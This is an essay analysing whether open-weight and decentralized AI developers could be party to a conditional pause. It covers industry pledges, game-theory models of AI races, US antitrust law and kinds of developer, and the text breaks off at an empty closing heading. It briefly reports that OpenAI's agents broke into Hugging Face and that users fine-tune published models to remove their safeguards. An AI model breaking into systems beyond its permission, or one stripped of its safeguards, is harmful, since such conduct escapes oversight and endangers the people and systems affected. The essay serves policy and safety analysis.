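# Can decentralized open-weight developers be party to a conditional pause on AI development?

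## Open-weight models and the idea of a conditional pause

A conditional pause on AI development is a promise by AI developers to stop or slow specified work if named conditions hold, usually that their competitors verifiably do the same. Several leading AI companies said in 2026 that they would accept some version of one. Those companies keep their best models closed, on their own servers. Smaller firms, universities, non-profit groups and collectives with no central authority also train capable models, and many publish them as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about four months in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A pause among the leading companies would not cover the people who build open-weight models unless they were brought into it too.

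The idea predates the companies' offers. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If that failed, the letter asked governments to impose a moratorium. More than 31,000 people signed it, but the laboratories continued training.

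### Weights, and what publishing them allows

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that determine how strongly each unit influences the next. During training, the developer runs an enormous number of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Running the trained model on a new question is called inference. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a set of files, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without repeating the training.

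A company with a closed model keeps those files to itself and sells access through an app or a programming interface. It can see what customers ask for, and it can refuse a customer, correct a fault or withdraw the model. A company that publishes the weights gives up that control. Users can then run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor them and they need not send sensitive data to a third party. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples, perhaps to handle a minority language or draft legal documents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists decentralized power and easier safety research among the benefits of open weights.

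The same access lets a user train a model's safeguards away. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, its staff fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become, and judged that the added danger was not substantial. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed have appeared since the release.

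"Open-weight" is a weaker label than "open source", which traditionally also requires the code and data. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that many supposedly open releases leave those out, so outsiders can alter the model but can't rebuild it from scratch. The missing code and data matter less for a pause than the weights, which are enough to use the model and train it further.

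Nobody can recall a published model. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but people who have already downloaded the files can upload them elsewhere. The developer also cannot force a correction onto those copies. A licence gives limited help. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models ended up in Chinese military use although Meta's licence prohibited it. A pause that starts after publication therefore leaves the published model in use and available for further training.

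### The stages a pause could restrict

"Stop development" could mean stopping any of several activities, and open-weight developers differ from closed ones in how much of each they control.

Research is the search for better methods, such as a new network design or a training recipe that needs fewer chips. A small group can do some of it with modest equipment, and once a method is published, every other developer can use it. This makes research the hardest activity to pause for both open and closed developers.

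Training has two main phases. In pre-training, the developer builds a base model from a huge and varied dataset, which for the largest models takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the base model for particular kinds of work, using far less computation. A pause on giant pre-training runs alone would still leave room for considerable progress. According to SemiAnalysis, when the Chinese company Z.ai announced its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said that the base model was the same as in GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. Post-training can also include distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation cannot surpass the best existing model, since it needs a stronger model to copy from, but some researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000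 examples. Once a base model's weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can continue post-training it, whatever the original developer has promised.

Releasing a model's weights is a separate decision from developing the model. The Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and sold subscriptions to it (Krywko 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*), but published the weights only on 27 July. For ten days K3 was in practice a closed model, and Moonshot could have left it that way. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk. By October Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model in cyber capabilities. A company loses fairly little by withholding weights, since it can go on selling access in the meantime. Withholding them limits who holds the new capability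 but does not slow the company's work on its next model.

After release, the developer of a closed model can still limit or stop inference and further modification, but the developer of an open-weight model has almost no control over either. Any restriction on an open-weight model then has to apply to whoever owns the hardware or distributes the copies. An open-weight developer's promise is therefore most useful before the weights are published.

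### Why developers attach a condition

A developer that stops alone risks losing customers, revenue and influence to those that continue. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support tools for deliberately limiting the pace of progress. The signatories describe each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to the text reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios called this the classic prisoner's dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Whether that name fits depends on how dangerous the developers think it is to continue, as a small table can show.

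Suppose two equally advanced developers, A and B, each choose whether to pause or continue. Each one's business is worth 3 while they stay level. If only one continues, it gains 2 and the other loses 2. Let *d* be each developer's expected loss from a disaster, which is possible if either continues and would harm both equally. The numbers are illustrative. The assumption that risk depends on the most advanced developer and falls on everyone comes from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026).

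| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 1 − *d*, B: 5 − *d* |
| **A continues** | A: 5 − *d*, B: 1 − *d* | A: 3 − *d*, B: 3 − *d* |

When *d* = 1, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing if B pauses. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 0 by pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by continuing whatever the other does, but they then get 2 each instead of the 3 they would get if both paused. When *d* = 3, A gets only 2 by continuing if B pauses, so it prefers the 3 from pausing. If B continues, A still prefers to continue, because it would lose the market by pausing without preventing the disaster. Once *d* exceeds 2, both pausing and both continuing are therefore stable, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

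If A promises to pause only for as long as B verifiably does, B can no longer get ahead while A stands still, which rules out the top-right and bottom-left cells. B then gets 3 if it pauses and 3 − *d* if it doesn't, so pausing is better for any *d* above zero. The condition works only if A can notice a breach and respond before B has secured its gain.

Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-maximizing firms that can change speed at any moment, while safety work advances at a steady rate *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. In the model, α measures how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profit, and β how strongly its rival's capability lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh express the danger of racing as an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as valuable as it is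 under the model's actual risk. If this hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown in the equilibria they mainly study. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing (limiting speed so that safety keeps up) still is. Between the cutoffs, either can be an equilibrium. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader whose rival always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows for a while and 0.3448 if it races at once. This small difference is enough to keep a profit-maximizing firm racing.

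If firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, pacing survives at moderate risk only when the delay between building a model and revealing it stays below a certain length. With a longer delay, a firm that cheats builds too large a lead before anyone can react.

All of this assumes that the developers fear the disaster. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always choose safe development collect 59 points each, while two who always choose unsafe development would collect 68 each if it carried no risk. If unsafe development brings a probability *p* of losing everything, its expected score falls to 68(1 − *p*), so mutual safety scores higher only when *p* exceeds about 13%. A developer who thinks the risk is smaller than that has no reason to want a mutual pause, even if a rival offers one conditionally.

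Two-player models also leave out most of the people this question concerns. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models rival states and defends the simplification by pointing to how concentrated the necessary computing power and talent are. That defence is reasonable for superpowers but much less so for people who publish models. With many unorganised developers, the condition "everyone else has stopped" is harder to check and easier to break because, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) observes, research is spread over many institutions, weights are easy to copy and training can go on in secret.

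### Open-weight and decentralized developers

A developer is open-weight if it publishes the weights of its finished models, and decentralized if it is a group with no single body able to direct or bind all its contributors. People often confuse the two, but the difference matters a great deal for a pause.

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from a centralized developer, Moonshot AI. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (Xinhua, *China Focus*, 2026). *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) confirms that anyone has been free to download, fine-tune and deploy it since 27 July. Moonshot alone trained the model and chose its release date, so a government or rival that wanted the developer to pause would know whom to ask.

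*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants trained a 72-billion-parameter model of the same name over ordinary internet connections, joining and leaving freely without needing approval. Each participant trained a copy of the model for 30 steps, compressed the resulting changes more than 146-fold and uploaded them. Software scored the contributions and chose which to merge, and a blockchain protocol handled coordination and rewards. *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) reports that about 20 participants took part and compares the result to a model one would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024. The model performs about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B on standard tests.

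Even this case is only partly decentralized, because an organisation, Covenant AI, ran the project. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. *Orion-100B*, from the rival project Macrocosmos AI, estimates that these cost about $50 an hour and argues that almost nobody could really join. Still, a promise by Covenant AI to stop would bind only Covenant AI. The participants own their hardware, and the team has published both the final weights and intermediate versions, so others could continue the training. Training across distant sites also doesn't make a developer decentralized. One company can do that with its own data centres, as Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* notes, and that company can still commit to a pause.

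The question of whether decentralized open-weight developers can be party to a conditional pause has three parts. Can anyone accept obligations on behalf of the people doing the work? If the developers refuse to commit, or break their commitment, can anyone make them comply? And does it matter if they neither commit nor comply?

A trailing developer's refusal to slow down can be compatible with a pause by the leader. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind races at full speed while the leader, if it is not already too far ahead of safety, holds back and lets it catch up. Once the two are level, the equilibrium requires the trailing firm to slow down too, and it does so because it is a single firm with profits to lose in a disaster. Roussel and colleagues find a worse possibility, which they call "Subversion", in which the leader pauses out of fear of catastrophe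 and the laggard, less afraid, uses the pause to overtake.

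## What the existing pledges ask for, and of whom

A complete conditional pause would specify six things: what triggers it, which activities it restricts, whose restraint it depends on, how the parties check one another, what ends it, and who settles disputes. AI companies and their staff published several texts about slowing down in 2026. Only one of them makes a pause depend on rivals pausing too, and it leaves three of the six points open.

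### From a conditional pause to pacing

The conditional pause is a single sentence in the Anthropic Institute's *When AI builds itself*, an essay that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published in June. The essay is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor. Favaro and Clark write that if systems existed for verifying that developers around the world had really stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", as long as other developers "at or near the frontier" verifiably did so too. This is a forecast of Anthropic's conduct, which is weaker than a promise, although Fortune (2026) reported that the company was "urging an industrywide pause".

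Favaro and Clark say that a credible pause must also specify what triggers it, what ends it and who adjudicates, and they leave all three for later. They acknowledge that verification would be difficult. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, the equipment has many other uses, and whoever quietly continues could take the lead. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify each other's restraint in principle, but such regimes took decades to build.

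The July staff statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks for pacing tools but contains no promise to pause. It now has 1,386 signatories, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Most of the others are employees who cannot commit their employers to anything. The statement is best read as a request for the verification systems that the June essay presupposes.

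OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked about pacing AI development without making it conditional on what rivals do. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its own training. Axios also quotes him telling a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt to new capabilities. The training pause was a response to OpenAI's own accident, and other developers didn't have to do anything for it to start or end.

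By September, Amodei had a fuller plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, defined pacing as making sure that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming it, and said explicitly that it does not mean halting training. The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
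2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed within hours, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented and the US government called it a hoax.

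The sequel, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), outlines a possible law. As Parekh summarises it, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, submit to testing by the government or licensed outsiders, and admit embedded evaluators. The testers could block internal training as well as release. Capability thresholds would stop a company from training or deploying a model whose safety and security had not kept up.

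The law would also require companies to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days. The difference of 46 to 76 days roughly measures how much more restraint Amodei wants when the rules also bind competitors. Häggström, who thinks the company should stop outright, calculates that if we are six model generations from losing control, waiting 14 days for each would delay that by 84 days in total.

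Amodei also writes in the November essay that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", which is hard to reconcile with the June essay. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that building it safely is possible. "Infeasible" is compatible with the June essay, since Favaro and Clark also thought that the necessary verification did not yet exist. "Undesirable" is harder to reconcile, because they had written that the option of a temporary pause would be good for the world. Perhaps Amodei means a general, open-ended stop. A short pause that included China and that everyone could verify would at least avoid his objection about authoritarian states. But a rival thinking of relying on the June sentence would want Anthropic to confirm that reading first.

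Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI could be built safely. This commitment requires nothing from competitors, but Anthropic alone would judge whether the condition had been met. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to secure its weights and improve alignment. It also suspended general releases of new frontier models. So although Amodei rejects stopping the whole field, pacing can include temporarily stopping one activity at one company.

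The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is only a safety pledge. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general.) Trump signed it with Amodei, Musk for xAI, Huang for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control: internal monitoring of capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the Accord morally binding,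 but it creates no legal duties. According to Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*, the text has no penalties or timeline, and Microsoft's and Amazon's representatives attended the lunch but did not sign.

| Text | Kind | What starts it, and what it restricts | Whose restraint it depends on | Checks, exit and adjudicator | Open-weight developers |
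|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June essay (Anthropic Institute) | Conditional pause, stated as an expectation | Trigger open; frontier development | Developers "at or near the frontier" | Verification essential but not yet available; exit and adjudicator open | Inside if near the frontier; "near" undefined |
| July staff statement (*Pacing the Frontier*) | Request to government | No trigger or restriction | Nobody's | Requests tools for pacing | Undefined |
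| Altman's podcast remark (Axios) | Pacing, as a possibility | New capability levels; rate of development | Unstated | Unstated | Undefined |
| September essay (Amodei) | Pacing | Applies now; rate of capability progress | Nobody's for step 1; democratic frontier companies for step 2; governments for step 3 | Embedded evaluators | Inside step 2 if a frontier company in a democracy |
| November essay, proposed law (Amodei) | Pacing, with power to block single models | New frontier model or capability threshold; training, release, use in AI research | Nobody's: the law would bind all companies in scope | Government or licensed testers; an agency could extend the wait | Inside if at or near the frontier and within the law's reach |
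| November essay, Anthropic's waiting period (Häggström) | Unilateral pacing | Each model that advances the frontier; its use in capability research | Nobody's | Ends after 14 days | Outside |
| White House Accord (Mascellino) | Safety pledge | No trigger; no limit on pace | Nobody's | Auditors and board committee; no penalties | Outside unless they sign |

### Where open-weight developers fall

These texts select developers by how close they are to the frontier, whether they are companies, and in one case whether they are in a democracy, but not by whether they publish their weights. Anthropic's omission of that criterion seems deliberate. In July, when US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* that Anthropic had never advocated banning such models, and called those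 without dangerous capabilities a public good. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory safety testing before release for both open and closed models.

For an identifiable company, then, a lot depends on what "near" means. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lag by four months, so their makers are among the developers whose restraint Anthropic is waiting for if "near" means within six months, but Anthropic could pause without them if it means within three. The June wording, which calls for well-resourced laboratories "in multiple countries", probably covers Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3. The second step of the September plan excludes Moonshot because it is Chinese, and only an agreement between governments would bring it in.

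The Accord treats open-weight publication even more loosely. Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia have all published open-weight models, so most of the Accord's signatories are open-weight developers some of the time. They can apply the internal controls until release. After that, they can monitor a model "during deployment" only for the copies on their own servers.

Under Amodei's proposed waiting period, a company with a closed model could sell access to it while keeping it from its own capability researchers for 60 days. An open-weight company that publishes on the first day cannot make anyone else's researchers wait, so it would have to withhold the weights for the full 60 days to follow the spirit of the rule. Moonshot and Z.ai have both held weights back before, but the legally required delay would be several times longer than Moonshot's ten days.

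None of these texts currently covers decentralized groups, mostly because models like Covenant-72B are nowhere near the frontier. Developers below the frontier would still face other laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting states to be free to go further than the federal rules in most areas, and wanting existing liability for harm to remain.

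The pledges' wording would fit a decentralized group badly if one did approach the frontier. The Accord's fourth layer requires a board of directors. Embedded evaluators need an organisation to work inside, and watching the people who run the coordination software would reveal little about what a participant does on privately owned machines. The June sentence fits worst, because it makes a pause conditional on "other developers" verifiably stopping, and no one could certify that on behalf of every contributor.

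### The 2023 scheme for coordinated pausing

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented under the staff statement that he would like laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms before the US government gets involved. They could work from a fairly detailed scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), which is built on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes the steps. Developers test their models. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it, and the other developers are told and pause work on similar models. Someone then investigates the capability and finds ways to make it safe, and work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

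This supplies two things that the June essay leaves open. A failed test is the trigger, and meeting the thresholds is the exit. The pause is also narrower than a halt to frontier development, since it covers only models that resemble the one that failed. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what makes developers comply:

- *Voluntary pausing.* Each developer decides for itself, and public pressure is the only sanction.
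- *A pausing agreement.* The developers commit to one another that they will pause under stated conditions.
- *A mutual auditor.* Each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, which runs the tests. If one developer's model fails, the others pause too.
- *Legal requirements.* The law obliges developers to run the tests and to pause when they find dangerous capabilities.

A centralized open-weight company could join any of the four pledges, but it would have to test its models before publishing them because it could not pause other people's work on them afterwards.

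A developer without central authority could take part only in voluntary pausing, and only through its individual contributors. Each could switch off their own machines after reading that a model had failed. The group could not sign a pausing agreement, because no signature would bind its members. An auditor could test the intermediate versions that a project like Covenant-72B publishes, perhaps more easily than it could test a closed model, but it would have no one to contract with for the pause. A legal requirement wouldn't need the group's consent. It would bind contributors and organisers wherever the law applied to them, without making them parties to the scheme.

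Public pressure only weakly supports the one remaining version. It works on companies with customers, staff and a reputation to protect, but a pseudonymous contributor has little of that at stake. Telling other developers about a failed test is also risky when anyone may join the group. A warning to every member of an open collective effectively tells the public that a certain kind of model has acquired a dangerous capability, and some readers would take it as a hint about what to build.

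### Whether competitors may lawfully agree

The versions with the firmest commitments are also the most exposed to US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and Felstead points out that a coordinated pause has the same form, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

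Voluntary pausing raises little concern, because a company that decides alone has made no agreement. A formal pausing agreement carries the greatest risk. The mutual auditor is easier to defend because each company contracts only with the auditor, but one firm's failed test still suppresses another firm's output. For Felstead, the central difficulty is that commitment, notification, verification and penalties for cheating are what make a pause work, and the same features prove that an agreement exists.

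Courts might not accept safety as a defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court replied that the Sherman Act assumes competition is good, and that an industry cannot defend itself by arguing the opposite. *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), which Felstead cites for the general rule against output limits, offers some hope. The Court applied the rule of reason because a sports league can't exist without some agreement among its teams, although the league still lost. AI companies would have to show that their industry is similarly unusual. Felstead thinks a court might view a monitored pause with a clear trigger more favorably, because most of the people at risk are not party to any transaction.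 A company's lawyers would still have to weigh years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and suits by state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal enforcers choose not to.

Companies that paused might also want to agree not to sell chips, cloud computing or model access to developers who had not. Unlike a pause, this would be a group boycott, with an obvious victim who has a reason to sue. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), makers of original dress designs had agreed not to supply shops that also sold copies. The Supreme Court ruled against them and said it would have done so even if copying were unlawful everywhere. An agreement by AI companies to cut off anyone who hosts models distilled from theirs would look similar. *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) limited per se treatment mainly to boycotters with market power or exclusive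 control of something that rivals need. Nvidia and the largest cloud companies could well fit that description. Each of them has much more freedom to refuse a customer on its own, but matching refusals after a joint meeting would raise suspicion of an agreement.

The same law also constrains the pacing proposals. Amodei acknowledged in September that some of the most useful coordination among companies is "legally challenging" and would need government support. The regular meetings under the Accord are probably legally safe as long as they deal with testing and auditing. An agreement at those meetings on how long everyone should wait before the next training run would be much harder to defend.

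Felstead proposes two remedies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, could state when they would judge a safety pause under the rule of reason. This would reassure companies about federal enforcement but would not stop private plaintiffs or states from suing. The cleaner remedy is a statute that requires developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because companies that stop to obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead considers a statute the less likely of the two in the near term, but companies may ask for one jointly because the Supreme Court has generally protected competitors who lobby together for legislation since the 1960s.

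A statute would also bind an American open-weight company that had refused to sign anything, so the companies that wanted a pause would have less reason to organise a boycott. Felstead warns against a general exemption from antitrust law, which companies could use as cover for ordinary collusion. Such an exemption would threaten small open-weight developers most, because if it permitted joint refusals to supply, a few of the largest companies could decide who was allowed to compete with them.

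## Which open-weight developers can make a promise and keep it

To be party to a pause, a developer has to accept its obligations, and others have to be able to hold the developer to them. Accepting them requires an identifiable person or organisation that can make the promise and has authority over those who do the work. Others can hold the developer to the promise only if they can check its conduct and it has something to lose by breaking the promise.

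These four tests differ in strictness. There can be no promise without a signatory. A signatory without authority can promise only its own conduct, which may still be worth having if it runs something the others need. The last two tests are matters of degree, and closed companies don't do especially well on them either. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the safety policies of twelve companies, with a median score of about 18%, and found the commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether the companies had kept them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. An open-weight developer therefore doesn't need a perfect record to be as credible as the companies already discussing a pause.

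### Companies that publish weights

Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, Mistral in France, and Reflection and Arcee in the United States pass the first two tests, at least until they publish. Each is a company whose managers decide what to train and when to release it.

In August, Z.ai used that authority to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, by two weeks according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. The delay was short and applied only to release, but Z.ai chose it without waiting for anyone else.

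Z.ai has also become easier to hold to a promise. A research group at Tsinghua University released the first GLM model in March 2021, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. The company, which Tsinghua researchers founded in 2019, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a valuation of $7 billion, according to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. A listed company has to publish accounts, so if Z.ai said it had stopped training but kept spending heavily on computing, investors would eventually have reason to ask why.

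But shareholders also make a pause financially harder. A Bloomberg Intelligence analyst quoted in eWeek thinks Z.ai is on a "completely unsustainable commercial footing". Two weeks without publishing did it little harm, but six months without a new model might ruin it. A company in that position has more to lose by keeping its promise than by breaking it.

DeepSeek does worse on verification. It has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive hacking, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) notes that it did not disclose the results. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models comparable to OpenAI's gpt-oss within weeks of it, but neither presented comparable evaluations. Rivals would find it hard to rely on DeepSeek's promise to pause when it publishes so little about its testing.

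The Chinese government can also overrule any of the four Chinese companies. In July, Xi Jinping urged the World AI Conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* infers that officials saw no unacceptable risk in the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. That tolerance may not extend to stronger models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging system in which companies could release basic models freely, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in China. If Moonshot promised its American rivals to stop training but Beijing wanted it to catch up, the promise probably wouldn't last. A promise that Beijing backed would be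 much firmer than one Moonshot made alone.

Mistral has the most to lose legally. It signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission gained the power to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls on 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall could hurt Mistral's business in its home market even if downloaded copies stayed in circulation. But the Commission can use these powers only to enforce the EU's AI Act, not a private agreement to pause.

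Mistral also seems unlikely to volunteer for a pause. After the Future of Life Institute ranked it last of nine companies on safety, Mistral replied that the index penalised open models, and that a handful of companies deciding behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else is itself a risk (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). A pause designed by a few frontier companies would fit that description.

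Reflection and Arcee depend more on publishing than Alibaba, which could rely on its other businesses for years. Open weights distinguish them from much larger American rivals, so a pause on releases would take away their main attraction. Washington also hasn't offered Reflection and Arcee an obvious way to accept obligations. In August the White House agreed to a voluntary framework with leading companies that lets the government review a frontier model for up to 30 days before release. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, the framework appears to leave out open-weight models, and even companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit one.

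### Universities and non-profit groups

The Swiss project Apertus could make and keep a promise much as a company could. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained its models on the centre's supercomputer, Alps, and published them in September 2025. The larger model has 70 billion parameters. All three institutions could sign an agreement, their employees would have to follow it, and the centre could confirm from its records that no large training run was under way. Cheating would put their public funding and scientific reputations at risk.

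Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, passes the tests for similar reasons. It publishes the training data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo models as well as the final weights, so outsiders can examine its past work far more closely than any closed company's. But they can't see a training run that Ai2 doesn't publish.

The same openness limits what a non-profit's promise can achieve. EleutherAI started in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server and became a non-profit institute in 2023. The institute can bind its staff and shut down its servers. But it publishes its training code under a licence that lets anyone use it, so a volunteer who disagrees can leave with a copy and continue the work on someone else's machines, even if EleutherAI keeps its promise. Someone leaving Ai2 could also continue its work, because the recipe is already public.

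The leaver lacks computing power. A few people with EleutherAI's code could train a small model, but they would need a new sponsor with thousands of chips to train one near the frontier. That sponsor would be easier to identify than the volunteers and could sign a conditional pause agreement.

### Volunteer and token-based networks

Decentralized networks also have organisations behind them. Nous Research, an American company, created Psyche, which uses the Solana blockchain to coordinate training across separately owned machines. Covenant AI trained the Covenant-72B model through Templar, a network that ran on the Bittensor blockchain and rewarded contributors with tokens. Both companies could sign a pause agreement, but only on their own behalf.

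If Covenant AI stopped merging contributions and paying for them, most participants would have little reason to keep their machines running, so keeping the promise would still interrupt the work until someone else set up a replacement.

Token rewards can also make contributors less willing to pause. Suppose a network pays 100 tokens a day, split equally among 20 contributors, so each earns 5. If ten of them stop because they think the work is dangerous, the other ten earn 10 each. Unless the token's price falls by half or more, the pause makes continuing more profitable and joining more attractive to newcomers. In a company, by contrast, the staff who stay don't automatically receive the wages of those who leave.

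Networks do well on one part of the third test. When a blockchain records contributions, anyone can see whether a particular run has stopped, which is more than outsiders can see of a run inside a company. But the record covers only that run, not what the owners do with the same chips afterward. The networks do badly on the fourth test, because token holders would probably lose money if the network stopped producing models as promised.

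### People who fine-tune or fork published models

The last kind of developer starts from someone else's weights. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by mid-2025, according to Özcan and colleagues, and many are modified versions of far fewer base models. Their makers range from students to established companies. Cursor, which makes coding software, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Nous Research trained Hermes 4.3 on Psyche, starting from a base model published by ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

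Cursor and Nous could each sign an agreement about their own work, but nobody could sign on behalf of everyone who modifies a published model. The original developer usually has no contractual control over them. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT License, which allows anyone to download, deploy and sell it, as the Beijing government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* confirms. The licence requires little more than keeping the copyright notice. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, points out that the model's built-in safeguards don't reliably restrict users either.

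Most of these developers matter little to a pause because they adapt a model to a narrow task without advancing the frontier. The exceptions are those who can do post-training on the scale of GLM-5.3's. That work takes substantial hardware and skilled staff, so these developers are likely to be companies that an agreement could name.

### What open developers have already signed

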